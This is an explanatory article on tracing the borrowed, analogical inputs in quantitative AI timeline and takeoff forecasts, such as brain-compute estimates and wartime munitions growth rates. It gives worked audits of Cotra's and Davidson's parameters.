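# Hidden analogical inputs in quantitative AI forecasting models

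## What the forecasting models compute and what counts as an analogical input

Quantitative AI forecasting models are sets of equations that turn assumptions about computing power, research and the economy into dates and growth rates. Some estimate the year in which AI could do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. Others estimate how economic growth changes as machines take over more of that work. Nobody has built an AI that can do all of that cognitive work, so there is no direct measurement of what training one takes. Modellers have filled such gaps partly with numbers from other subjects, such as the computing power of the human brain or the growth of munitions output in wartime. These borrowed numbers are analogical inputs, and finding them requires some knowledge of what the models calculate.

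### A requirement, a supply and a date

Many of the models share a core that goes back to Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that affects the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. In a 2022 summary, Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, divided the forecast into two questions: how much compute it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020, and when a developer could afford that much.

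Compute here is a count of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. OpenAI's paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gives the figures needed to calculate it for GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020. The model had 174.6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and was trained on 300 billion tokens (fragments of words), with about six operations per parameter for each token. Multiplying these gives 3.14e23 FLOP (3.14 × 10²³). Forecasters compare such figures in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten.

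Better algorithms reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a raw count of operations understates progress. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying physical compute by the efficiency of the algorithms, with 2020 algorithms set to one. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, gives the example of a FLOP with 2025 software that is worth ten with 2020 software. At that rate, a training run of 1e25 physical FLOP counts as 1e26 effective FLOP. The measure assumes that some quantity of compute, however huge, would have been enough even with the ideas of 2020, and that new ideas only reduce the quantity needed. Davidson lists this assumption among the framework's limitations.

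If effective compute grows at a constant rate, the arrival date is a matter of "simple division", as Scott Alexander puts it in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026):

years = (log10 requirement − log10 current effective compute) / OOMs gained per year

Davidson's median requirement is 1e36 FLOP, and GPT-3 used 3e23 FLOP in 2020. The base-10 logarithms of these figures are 36 and about 23.5, so the gap is about 12.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs). If effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 each year, the rate that Alexander finds in both Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts, it gains about 0.56 OOMs a year. Dividing 12.5 by 0.56 gives about 22 years, which puts the arrival around 2042.

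The two halves of the formula respond differently to error. A requirement ten times too high delays the date by 1/0.56, or 1.8 years, however far away the date is. An error in the growth rate stretches or shrinks the whole wait: the same 12.5 OOMs take 31 years at 0.4 OOM a year and 18 years at 0.7. (Growth since 2020 has been faster than any of these rates, at about 10.7x a year on Alexander's figures.)

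Real models let the growth rate vary. Davidson reports that Cotra's forecast reaches a requirement of about 1e36 in 2050, eight years later than the constant-growth calculation does. One reason is that Cotra slowed the growth of spending on the largest training run to 3% a year once that spending reached about $200 billion. Cotra also treated the requirement as a probability distribution, so the forecast gives a probability for each year instead of a single date. Epoch AI reports these probabilities as about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

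The same division applies when a modeller bases the requirement on AI benchmark scores instead of biology. The modeller extends the trend in scores to the level that full automation seems to require, then works out the effective compute that corresponds to that level.

### What the larger models add

In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, AI speeds up its own development. At each time step, the model calculates the effective compute in the largest training run and converts it into the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform. AI then takes over that share of the work in chip design and algorithm research, so hardware and software improve faster and the next training run is larger. In the formula, the denominator rises as the numerator shrinks. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, going from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them takes about 12 years on human investment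 alone, and about 5 years once AI contributes.

*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, contains a similar loop and connects it to the rest of the economy. It computes investment by assuming an imaginary planner who divides each year's production between consumption, chips, research and other capital to maximise the long-run value of consumption. Automation raises the production available to divide.

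Growth models start from the economy. In Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, output comes from a large set of tasks, each performed by either people or machines, and automation switches a task from people to machines. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another (their elasticity of substitution is below one), so even unlimited output of most tasks leaves total output finite, held back by the "weak links", the tasks in shortest supply. The model anchors its forecast to the record of past automation, whereas Cotra's uses a compute requirement. The families of models overlap, since the Full Takeoff Model also uses a task equation from the economics of automation.

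### What makes an input analogical

Terms from the psychology of analogy fit these models well. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which "the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements", and adds that it invites people to project inferences from one case to the other. The source is the case that supplies the inference, and the target is the case that receives it. In the standard example from *Analogical Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2012), the source is a plumbing system and the target is an electric circuit.

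An analogical input is a number or the form of an equation that a modeller takes from something other than AI and applies to AI because the two seem alike. Davidson's forecast of spending on AI chips contains a clear example. In the model, world spending on compute doubles about every three years once investors grasp what AI is worth. The evidence for this rate includes recent semiconductor revenue, the time it takes to build a chip factory, and the expansion of munitions production in wartime. Munitions are the source of the analogy and chips are the target. Davidson infers a growth rate from the relation they share, the growth of one industry's output "when there is suddenly very large demand".

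An analogy can influence a modeller without becoming an input to the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* distinguishes using analogies to suggest ideas from using them to justify conclusions, though it grants that the two are hard to separate. For example, a comparison with brains might only prompt someone to study compute, and they could then base the forecast on measurements of AI. A useful test for an audit is to remove the analogy and check whether other evidence supports the same number equally well. If it does, the analogy was only a prompt; otherwise, it was an input.

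Three other sorts of entry fill the same models, and each calls for a different check.

Some inputs are trends that researchers have measured on AI itself. Ho and colleagues (2024) found that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell about threefold a year for models from 2012 to 2023. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the fall at 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025, including the training that follows the main run. These estimates differ widely, which shows that a measured input can be very uncertain, but more data on AI can narrow that uncertainty. An analogical input is also uncertain because its source may not resemble the target in the way that matters, and better data on the source cannot settle that. For example, complete data on wartime shell production would not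 show whether chip factories can expand in the same way.

Other inputs are bare judgements. In the Full Takeoff Model, investment in AI accelerates when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, which is Davidson's best guess about when companies and governments will "wake up". An auditor can compare this figure with other people's guesses, or vary it and see whether the result changes.

And some lines are accounting identities, true by the definition of their terms. Davidson's breakdown of supply is one:

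effective compute in the largest run = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Because the three terms multiply, their growth rates add. No evidence could refute this, but the growth rates themselves can be borrowed from other cases. The Full Takeoff Model uses wartime munitions as an input to the growth of its last term.

Many inputs combine measurement with judgement. To estimate the pace of algorithmic progress, Cotra started from a measurement showing that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved about every 16 months. Cotra then lengthened the halving time to two or three years, judging that progress would be slower towards transformative AI than on a narrow benchmark. Extrapolating from image classifiers to transformative AI also relies on a likeness between the two, but it uses nothing from another field.

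### Numbers, ranges, weights and equations

The easiest analogies to spot are single numbers. Cotra centred her estimate of the compute needed to run a transformative model on about 1e16 FLOP for each second of human-equivalent thinking, ten times the central estimate for the brain. The brain estimate is the analogical input, and the factor of ten is a judgement about how crude the AI designs of 2020 were.

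An analogy can also set the width of a range. Cotra's compute requirement is proportional to the "effective horizon length", roughly how much experience a system needs before it can tell whether a change to it has helped. Cotra called this the largest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. One argument for the long end is that transformative work may need abilities that natural selection shaped over generations lasting years. In the version Epoch AI describes, the range runs from 1 to 1e9 seconds, which is nine OOMs of compute, or 16 years of arrival time at 0.56 OOM a year.

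Analogies can also enter a forecast less conspicuously, through the weights given to different estimates. Cotra took a weighted average of several estimates of the requirement. One estimate equates the requirement with the computation that a human brain performs between birth and the age of 32, about 1e27 FLOP. Cotra raised its median to about 1e28 and gave it a weight of only 5%. One reason Epoch AI lists for distrusting the low figure is that human inventions in other fields tend to be less efficient than their counterparts in nature. A reader who checks only the brain figure will miss this comparison with other technologies, which helped to discount it.

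The hardest to see is an analogy in the shape of an equation. *GATE* describes progress in chips with

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × I^λ

where H is the number of operations per year that a dollar of hardware performs, I is investment in research, and θ, φ and λ are constants. Software has an equation of the same form. If φ is positive, progress gets harder as it accumulates: with φ equal to 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth that a given investment buys. The form comes from work by the economist Charles Jones in 1995 on the productivity of whole economies. Other researchers have since applied it to particular technologies, and the GATE paper defends it as flexible enough for chips and algorithms. That may be right. But the equation assumes that φ stays the same however far efficiency climbs, and estimating φ from data on chips leaves that assumption where it was. A model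 can therefore have measured constants inside a borrowed form.

### Why a borrowed number looks like a measured one

In the worked example, 23.5 is subtracted from 36.

The 23.5 comes from the published size of GPT-3 and length of its training text, and anyone can redo the multiplication. The 36 is the median of a distribution that Davidson adapted from Cotra's, whose parts are based on brains and evolution. Both numbers enter the calculation in the same way, so a reader can't tell from the answer of 22 years that only the 23.5 rests on a measurement of AI.

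The borrowed figure affects the result considerably. When Davidson reran the Full Takeoff Model with a distribution centred on 1e31, the median date for full automation of cognitive work moved from 2043 to about 2034. Davidson also ranked the parameters by how much they affect the speed of the transition from partial to full automation. The compute requirement ranked first, and the extra compute needed to get from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do all of them ranked second. Davidson's estimate of this second parameter draws partly on brain size and IQ.

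The choice of source has an even larger effect in Jones and Tonetti's model. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 when they calibrate the model to the history of the whole US private business sector, but incomes become infinite around 2060 when they calibrate the same equations to the computer industry.

Monte Carlo simulation, in which a modeller runs the model thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs, does not distinguish inputs based on analogy from inputs measured on AI. Davidson drew most parameters by one rule, half the time between a conservative value and the best guess and half the time between the best guess and an aggressive value. Under that rule, a growth rate based partly on wartime munitions is drawn the same way as a rate measured on AI. The spread of results reflects the ranges the modeller chose, so it includes doubt about whether a source fits its target only if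 the modeller widened the range to allow for it.

The modellers were open about these inputs. Cotra put the biological anchors in the title of her report, and Davidson describes some of the evidence as only "weakly-relevant". Readers lose track of a number's origin mainly when another model reuses it. For the Full Takeoff Model, Davidson took Cotra's distribution, raised it by one order of magnitude because full automation is a higher bar than transformative AI, and cut the chance that the requirement exceeds all the computation of evolution from 10% to 4%. The interactive version of the model lists reasons for the preferred inputs, but the next modeller can copy the 1e36 without including them.

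## How to trace each parameter to its source

An auditor starts from a number in a model and works back to the original measurement. In the Full Takeoff Model, for example, chip spending grows 22% a year, so the auditor has to find out what else grew at about that rate and why chip spending should do the same. Two methods from the study of policy models help with this.

### Pedigree grading and sensitivity auditing

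Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz devised the NUSAP system for describing uncertain numbers. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. For chip spending, the numeral is 22, the unit is per cent a year, and the spread is 10% to 40%, because Davidson would be surprised by a figure outside that range. Assessment is a judgement of how far to trust the figure. Pedigree describes how people arrived at it, and analysts usually score it from 0 to 4 on several criteria. One criterion, empirical basis, runs from speculation at 0 to a large set of direct measurements at 4. Another, proxy, is how close the thing measured is to the thing wanted. Proxy matters most for analogical inputs, because an exact count of wartime shells could score 4 for empirical basis but only 1 for proxy as evidence about chips.

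Sensitivity auditing, developed by Andrea Saltelli and colleagues, extends sensitivity analysis. Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input contributes to the uncertainty in a result, but it usually takes the equations and the list of inputs as given. An auditor using Saltelli's checklist of seven rules questions those too, looks for assumptions and for uncertainty that someone has inflated or played down, and asks whether the model addresses the right question. *Unpacking the modelling process via sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) argues that acknowledging what a model's results depend on helps developers and users talk to each other.

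Sensitivity auditing helps an auditor find doubtful inputs, and pedigree grading helps score them. Neither method has a standard entry for the source and target of an analogy, so an audit of AI forecasts has to add one.

### The steps of the audit

1. List every parameter and equation, including ranges, caps, weights and correlations. For the Full Takeoff Model, Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website where anyone can change the parameters and read the equations.
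2. Follow each citation back to the first measurement, or to the person who made the guess. Write down every adjustment on the way, such as a discount or an average.
3. Name the source and the target narrowly. "War production" is too vague, because aircraft, ships and shells may have grown at different rates.
4. Write the similarity claim as a sentence that could be false. "Chips are like munitions" can't be checked. "Chip output can grow as fast as munitions output did, because demand limits neither" can be.
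5. Grade the measurement of the source and the similarity claim separately, from 0 to 4.
6. Note which other parameters rest on the same analogy.
7. Record how far the model's output moves when the parameter moves across its range, and when the analogy is removed. Then repeat this with all the parameters that share the analogy.

### Chip spending and wartime munitions

The 22% comes from Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), which describes its investment figures as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". Davidson compared several growth rates:

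- The revenue of the whole semiconductor industry grew by 6% to 18% a year, depending on the period.
- The revenue of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, grew by 14% to 29%.
- Munitions output in the countries that fought the Second World War mostly grew by 20% to 45%, though the US figure was as high as 80%, from a low base.
- A chip factory takes two to five years to build. If the number of factories doubles in that time, it grows by 14% to 35% a year.

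Davidson set aside industry-wide revenue as the least informative figure because demand had held it back. From the other three, Davidson took narrower ranges of 15–30% for TSMC, 20–30% for munitions and 10–25% for factory building. The midpoints of 22.5%, 25% and 17.5% average just under 22%. These are continuous growth rates, so the doubling time is 0.693/0.22, or 3.2 years.

Davidson lowered the munitions range from 20–45% to 20–30% before including it in the average, because chips have a much more complicated supply chain and because wartime governments refitted existing factories, which is not possible for the most advanced chips. So the model's input is a wartime growth rate reduced for these differences, and the size of the reduction is a judgement.

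Without munitions, the average is 20%. But the remaining evidence about the target is also indirect. TSMC can grow by taking customers and staff from its rivals, which the world's chip industry cannot do. The factory estimate assumes that each existing plant can supply the expertise for a new plant in the time it takes to build the new one, and Davidson calls that assumption aggressive.

### Hardware research and the post-war United States

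Davidson also needed a growth rate for spending on chip research after the "wake-up", and chose 17% a year. Part of the evidence is US research spending around and after the Second World War. Defence research grew by 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, civilian research by 17% from 1950 to 1966, and space research by 36% from 1954 to 1966, from a small base. Davidson treated these rates as weak evidence for growth of 10–30% a year.

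Davidson also used evidence from the chip industry. Research spending grew by 17% a year from 2016 to 2021 at ASML, which makes chip-making machines, and by 19% at Nvidia, but by only 4% to 5% at TSMC. He read these figures as weak evidence for a rate closer to 20%, so the central estimate of 17% would be reasonable even without the post-war programmes.

The upper limit depends more on analogy than the central value does. Davidson would be surprised by growth above 35%, partly because even space research did not grow faster than that in the 1950s. An auditor who checked only the central value would wrongly conclude that the analogy hardly matters.

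Tracing the number also reveals an inconsistency in the *Takeoff speeds report*, which equates 17% growth with a doubling time of about 3.5 years. A 3.5-year doubling time corresponds to 20% growth. Davidson's summary gives about four years, which matches 17%.

Here are the two audit rows side by side. The grades are provisional because the munitions and research figures come from linked spreadsheets, and a full audit would also examine the statistics behind those spreadsheets.

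| | Chip spending | Hardware research spending |
|---|---|---|
| Value and range | 22% a year (10–40%) | 17% a year (8–35%) |
| Source | Munitions output of countries in the Second World War | US defence, civilian and space research, 1950s and 1960s |
| Target | World output of AI chips after the wake-up | World spending on chip research after the wake-up |
| Similarity claim | When demand is nearly unlimited, chip output can grow almost as fast as munitions output did | Chip research can absorb money as fast as post-war US research did |
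| Known differences | More complex supply chain; few factories to refit | Larger starting base; stronger financial incentive |
| Grade for source data | 3 | 3 |
| Grade for similarity | 1 | 1 |
| Other evidence | TSMC revenue; time to build a factory | Research budgets of ASML, Nvidia and TSMC |
| Parameters that share it | None directly | Growth of software research spending |

Both similarity claims get a 1 because the source and target have something in common, but nobody has shown that growth in one predicts growth in the other.

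### How far the output moves

The last step needs a calculation. Davidson has a simplified version of the model that leaves out AI's own contribution to research. In it, effective compute must grow by four OOMs to get from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. One OOM comes from using a larger share of the world's chips for the largest training run. The other three, a factor of 1,000, come from more chips, better chips and better software. The time t in years then satisfies

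ln 1000 = c·t + 5.2 × ln[1 + (0.05/h)(e^(h·t) − 1)] + 1.25·s·t

where c, h and s are the growth rates of spending on chips, hardware research and software research. The 5.2 and 1.25 are Davidson's estimates of how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research spending doubles. The middle term is more complicated because chip efficiency depends on all past research. If annual spending had been growing at 5% and jumps to 17% growth, the cumulative total takes years to catch up.

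With Davidson's central values of 22%, 17% and 25%, t is 7.5 years. Changing the inputs gives:

| Change | Years to cross |
|---|---|
| Chip spending at 20% (munitions removed) | 7.6 |
| Chip spending from 10% to 40% | 8.4 to 6.4 |
| Hardware research at 10%, the top of the range for other research fields | 8.2 |
| Hardware research from 8% to 35% | 8.4 to 6.0 |
| All three rates at the low or high end of their ranges | 11.7 to 4.8 |

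So removing munitions from the average costs less than two months. Moving either of the two rates across its whole range changes the answer by two years or a little more, but moving all three rates together changes it by almost seven. (Davidson's range for software research is 15% to 40%.)

In the full model, neither of these growth rates is among the top seven parameters in Davidson's ranking. But that ranking comes from changing one parameter at a time, and Epoch AI calls it a "superficial sensitivity analysis". In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's work warns that holding the other parameters at their default values can mislead, because a parameter may matter more when the others are different. The reviewer suggests averaging over the other parameters' possible values and testing pairs for interactions, which variance-based sensitivity analysis can do.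 Davidson's Monte Carlo simulation does let parameters move together, with a strong correlation between the growth rates of different kinds of AI investment.

### Common mistakes

Tracing a parameter past its nearest citation can show whether two forecasts agree independently. Davidson's model has software efficiency growing at about 31% a year after the wake-up, close to Cotra's 28%. But Davidson, like Cotra, started from a measurement on image classifiers, which implied that efficiency doubles 2.5 times for each doubling of research spending. Davidson then halved this to 1.25, explicitly to stay consistent with Cotra's discount. The agreement is therefore partly a result of copying and adds little evidence.

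A forecast can also keep using an old number after its source has changed. The *Takeoff speeds report* caps world spending on chips at 10% of world output, about $10 trillion a year. This cap is based on an analogy with wages, which make up about 60% of output. Davidson reasoned that chips doing the work of brains might earn a comparable share, then cut that share heavily to allow for other costs. To cap spending on hardware research, Davidson took the ratio of research to revenue in today's chip industry and applied it to future chip revenue of $30 trillion, three times the chip cap in the same document. This gave a research cap of 3% of world output, while Davidson's summary gives 1%. The error probably has little effect, since 17% growth would take about 20 years to reach the higher cap, but an auditor should record which version of a model each number comes from.

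Another mistake is to count one analogy as several independent pieces of evidence. To estimate the effective FLOP gap (how much more effective compute full automation takes than 20% automation), Davidson weighted eight considerations from 1 to 5. Differences in brain size between animal species got a 2, and differences between humans got a 3. The two comparisons use separate data, but both assume that ability rises with the size of an AI model roughly as it does with the size of a brain. If that assumption is wrong, both estimates fail. Their combined weight is 5, the same as the highest weight given to any single consideration.

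Auditors can also miss an analogy in an equation. In the Full Takeoff Model, spending switches to a faster growth rate at the wake-up and keeps growing at that rate until it reaches a cap. Wartime mobilisation follows this pattern because a war has a starting date. AI companies might instead raise spending gradually as their revenue grows, or all at once. Davidson calls the assumptions about investment before and after the wake-up "hacky" and worries that the model leaves out a one-time jump in research spending, which would bring faster chip progress sooner.

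Even an accounting identity can contain a hidden assumption once it is filled with numbers. Modellers who use the identity for effective compute usually treat software efficiency as the same for small and large training runs. The reviewer points to measurements from 2021 that compare transformers, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called LSTMs. The advantage of transformers grew roughly as the 0.18 power of compute. If that held from 1e24 to 1e36 FLOP, an efficiency figure from the smaller scale would be too low by a factor of about 150 at the larger one. This is an extrapolation within AI, not an analogy with another field, but an auditor finds it in the same way, by asking where each term was measured and where the model applies it.

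Finally, an expert's guess may contain an analogy that the expert mentions only in passing, or not at all. For the 25% growth rate for software research in the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson starts with the 17% for hardware research and raises it because the software sector is smaller and was already growing by 20% or more. The software figure therefore partly reflects post-war defence and space research. When a model gives only the final guess, the auditor can ask the expert which past cases came to mind and what would have made the number twice as high. If the expert names a particular precedent, it needs its own row in the audit.

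## Brain computation as an estimate of the compute AI needs

The compute requirement in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model traces back to Cotra, and through Cotra to a study of the human brain. In that study, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith asked how many FLOP per second would be enough to do any cognitive task that a human brain can do, given the right software. After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP per second is enough, and put the chance that more than 1e21 is needed at less than 10%.

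Carlsmith compares using the brain to estimate the compute AI needs to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. The count gives a number of bricks that is enough, but not the minimum. An estimate of the brain's computation is also of little help in predicting when AI will match the brain. For example, the Fugaku supercomputer already ran at 4e17 FLOP per second in 2020, but nobody had software that could make it do what a brain does.

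### How Carlsmith counted

Carlsmith used four methods and put most weight on the "mechanistic" one, which adds up the computation needed to imitate the signals that neurons send each other. The brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the junctions between neurons, and an electrical spike reaches each of them about 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 1e13 to 1e15 spikes arrive each second. The simplest model uses one FLOP per arriving spike to add the synapse's effect to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 FLOP to cover learning and more complicated effects, which gives a range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP per second.

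Even basic quantities, such as how often neurons fire, are uncertain. Many earlier estimates assumed a rate of around 100 times a second. Carlsmith uses a lower rate, mainly because of limits on the brain's energy. According to a 2003 calculation, the cortex has enough energy for an average of only about 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. Electrodes may also have overstated the rate by picking up the most active cells.

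The choice of what to count matters more. If a simulation has to update every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives, the total is at least 1e17 to 1e18. To reproduce a single simulated neuron, one group needed a neural network so large that the same approach would take 1e21 for the whole brain. But about ten variables can often summarise the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons, so a model of every synapse may be far more detailed than necessary.

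| Method | What Carlsmith calculates | FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Spikes arriving at synapses × FLOP per spike | 1e13 to 1e17 |
| Functional, visual cortex | FLOP of an image classifier ÷ share of the brain doing similar work | 1e13 to 3e17 |
| Functional, retina | FLOP of a program that imitates the retina × 1,000 to 1,000,000 | 1e12 to 1e20 |
| Limit | Brain's power supply ÷ least energy that erasing a bit can take | At most about 7e21 |
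| Communication | Computing power of machines that move data about as fast as the brain | At most 1e14, or 1e16 to 3e17 |

### Which of the methods are analogies

The functional method is an analogy. Carlsmith finds a program that does roughly what a piece of neural tissue does, then assumes that the rest of the brain needs as much computation for its size. For the visual cortex, the program is EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that uses about 1e9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching them takes 1e10 FLOP per second. In the middle version of the estimate, Carlsmith multiplies this by 100, to 1e12, because the classifier makes mistakes that people don't. He then supposes that the matching work occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. Dividing 1e12 by those shares gives 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP per second for the whole brain. Carlsmith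 calls the 1% and the factor of 100 "very made-up".

That calculation uses AI as the source of the analogy and the brain as the target, while Cotra's forecast does the reverse. So any support that the 1e15 figure gets from image classifiers is evidence about AI that has been converted into an estimate for the brain, using two guesses, and then applied back to AI.

Estimates based on the retina depend heavily on which program is chosen to imitate it. Detecting edges and motion takes about 1e9 calculations a second, but neural networks that predict the firing of individual retinal cells take 1e13 to 1e14. Both imitate the retina incompletely, and they differ by four or five orders of magnitude before being scaled up to the brain.

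The communication method assumes that evolution balanced computing against data transfer much as chip designers do. Carlsmith did not check its numbers and gave it little weight. The limit method relies on a physical law under which a computer at body temperature, running on the brain's 20 watts, can erase at most 7e21 bits a second. But this caps the compute needed only if imitating the brain takes no more than one FLOP for each bit the brain could erase. Several of the experts found that plausible, though it doesn't follow from the physical law.

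Although the mechanistic method looks the most like a measurement, it also assumes a similarity: that one spike at a synapse does about as much useful work as 1 to 100 FLOP. Carlsmith tested the reasoning on the V100, a graphics chip whose speed he knew. The chip has about 2e10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 1e9 times a second. Allowing one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2e19 FLOP per second, about 200,000 times the chip's actual speed. An investigator who doesn't know how a system works may count its parts at the wrong level, and nobody knows which level is right for the brain.

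### From brain speed to training compute

The brain's computing speed is used to estimate how fast a trained system has to run. Cotra used several "anchors" to get from that speed to the total compute needed to train the system.

The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's computing speed by the time it takes to grow up. Thirty-two years is about 1e9 seconds, so a speed of 1e15 FLOP per second gives 1e24 FLOP, about three times the compute used to train GPT-3. Epoch AI reports 1e27 for this product, and Cotra used 1e28 instead. Even Carlsmith's highest mechanistic speed, 1e17 FLOP per second, would give only 1e26, so at least two of the four OOMs between 1e24 and 1e28 must be adjustments. There were reasons to adjust upwards. Epoch AI notes that the low figure implies a substantial chance that a system trained with as much compute as AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing StarCraft II,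 would be transformative. Google's PaLM, a language model from 2022, used 2.5e24 FLOP, already more than the unadjusted product.

The neural network anchors take only the running speed from the brain. The amount of training comes from scaling laws, which are regularities that researchers have measured in how much data AI models of different sizes need. Cotra's formula is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

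F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process as much information as a person does in one second. P is the model's number of parameters. The number of training samples is K × P^α, where K and α come from scaling research. H, the effective horizon length, is the duration of each sample in subjective seconds.

Cotra illustrates the horizon with a model that answers customer service calls. Cotra's best guess for its horizon was much shorter than the few minutes a call lasts, because much of the training goes into producing sensible English, which a model can practise one word at a time. Running a company for several years might give useful feedback only at the end, and then each sample would require years of computation. Cotra split the possibilities into short horizons (up to 17 minutes), medium ones (up to 12 days) and long ones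 (up to 32 years), and treated each factor of ten within a group as equally likely.

The genome anchor uses the same formula but sets the number of parameters equal to the number of bytes in the human genome. It treats the genome as what training has to find. Evolution gets feedback on a genome only over a lifetime, so the anchor makes sense only with long horizons.

These are the weights and medians as Epoch AI gives them:

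| Anchor | Weight | Median FLOP | Uses human brain speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 1e28 | Yes |
| Neural network, short horizon | 15% | 1e32 | Yes |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3e34 | Yes |
| Neural network, long horizon | 20% | 1e37 | Yes |
| Genome | 10% | 1e33 | Yes |
| Evolution | 10% | 1e41 | No |
| All of these are too low | 10% | | No |

Some sources swap the weights for short and long horizons, giving 20% for short and 15% for long, so an auditor should take them from Cotra's published code. The swap would lower the weighted average of the logarithms by about 0.3 OOM, which brings arrival forward by about half a year at the rate of 0.56 OOM a year used earlier. The weights in the table give an average of about 34.8, close to the logarithm of the 1e35 that Davidson started from before adding an order of magnitude.

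Five of the anchors, which together carry 80% of the weight, use the human brain's computing speed. An error in that speed would affect all five, so they are less independent than they look.

### The medium-horizon anchor, step by step

The calculation below uses central values. Cotra worked with full distributions, so it only approximates what her code does.

| Step | Result | Where it comes from |
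|---|---|---|
| Speed of the brain | 1e15 FLOP per second | Borrowed from the brain |
| Multiply by 10 for cruder designs | 1e16 FLOP per subjective second | Judged |
| Divide by about 30 | 3e14 parameters | Measured on AI, borrowed and judged |
| Apply a scaling law | About 1e14 samples | Measured on AI, then extrapolated |
| Take the middle of the medium range | 3e4 seconds per sample, about nine hours | Judged, partly from evolution |
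| Multiply speed, samples and horizon | 3e34 FLOP | Arithmetic |

The third step contains borrowed numbers that are easy to miss. Cotra describes the ratio of computation to parameters as a "rough empirical relationship", which is true of one of its two components, the 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter that typical neural networks perform each time they process an input. To convert this to a rate per second, Cotra also had to estimate how often a transformative model would process an input. She chose 0.1 to 10 times a second, based on the firing rate of synapses, how fast people talk, read and type, and human reaction times. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, with a midpoint of 10 on a logarithmic scale. Cotra used about 30 because she expected researchers to keep the number of parameters low.

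The table uses the number of samples that reproduces Epoch AI's median of 3e34. Extrapolating to that number from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training data, implies that data grows roughly as the 0.8 power of model size. The same rule gives about 4e9 samples for the genome anchor, since a genome of three billion base pairs, at two bits each, holds about 750 million bytes. Multiplying those samples by 1e16 FLOP per second and a horizon of 3e7 seconds gives 1.2e33 FLOP, close to the median in the table of anchors.

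Cotra ties a model's parameter count to the compute it uses per second, so the estimate of brain computation affects total training compute both directly and through the amount of data. The total therefore rises as the 1.8 power of the brain estimate. If that estimate is ten times too high, the training requirement is about 63 times too high, which adds 3.2 years at a growth rate of 0.56 orders of magnitude a year. Across Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, the forecast arrival date moves by almost 13 years.

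The fixed ratio of 30 sometimes exaggerates the effect of an error. If neurons fire ten times as often as Carlsmith thinks, brain speed is ten times higher. One of Cotra's reasons for her number of inputs per second would then support a number ten times higher too. If she used that number, the parameter count would stay the same, and the compute requirement would rise by a factor of 10. Because the ratio is fixed, the requirement rises by a factor of 63 instead.

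Most of the 3e34 comes from the length of training, which is derived from the scaling law and the horizon. A nine-hour sample repeated 1e14 times amounts to about 100 billion years of experience, some three billion times what a person has by age 32. The speed of computation is based on the brain.

### What has to be similar

The anchors rest partly on the claim that systems which do the same cognitive work perform similar numbers of arithmetic operations. Carlsmith chose FLOP as his unit partly because Cotra needed estimates in FLOP, and he warns that memory and data transfer limit computers just as much. In his figures, the number of V100 chips that match a brain depends heavily on the unit. Ten chips match a brain that runs at 1e15 FLOP per second, but matching a brain's memory takes about 3,000 to 30,000 chips if each synapse counts as one byte. A single V100 uses as much power as 15 brains.

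Cotra judges that a transformative model will use its operations about a tenth as efficiently as the brain does. Carlsmith suggests that the brain might be easy to beat because evolution had to keep it small, low in energy use and buildable from a short genome, and could never redesign it from scratch. But biological machinery is sometimes extremely energy-efficient. The enzymes and ribosomes that build proteins use several orders of magnitude less energy per operation than the best supercomputers.

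Cotra also assumes that scaling laws measured on the models of 2020 carry over to a model about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3, trained on samples that last for hours. The extrapolation in size is fairly robust, because even if data had to grow in direct proportion to parameters, the number of samples would rise from 1e14 to 5e14, or by 0.7 OOM. The extrapolation to long horizons is much weaker. A language model can learn from every token, but under the formula a task with feedback every nine hours needs just as many samples, each taking nine hours of computation. If shorter exercises could teach most of the skill, as Cotra expected for customer service, the requirement would fall by several OOMs.

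The brain data deserves about a 2 on the 0-to-4 scale used for munitions, because anatomists have counted neurons well but the amount of computation per spike is a guess. The first two similarity claims each deserve a 1. The scaling law could score 3 for its data because it was measured well on AI, but it scores no more than 1 as a proxy for nine-hour tasks.

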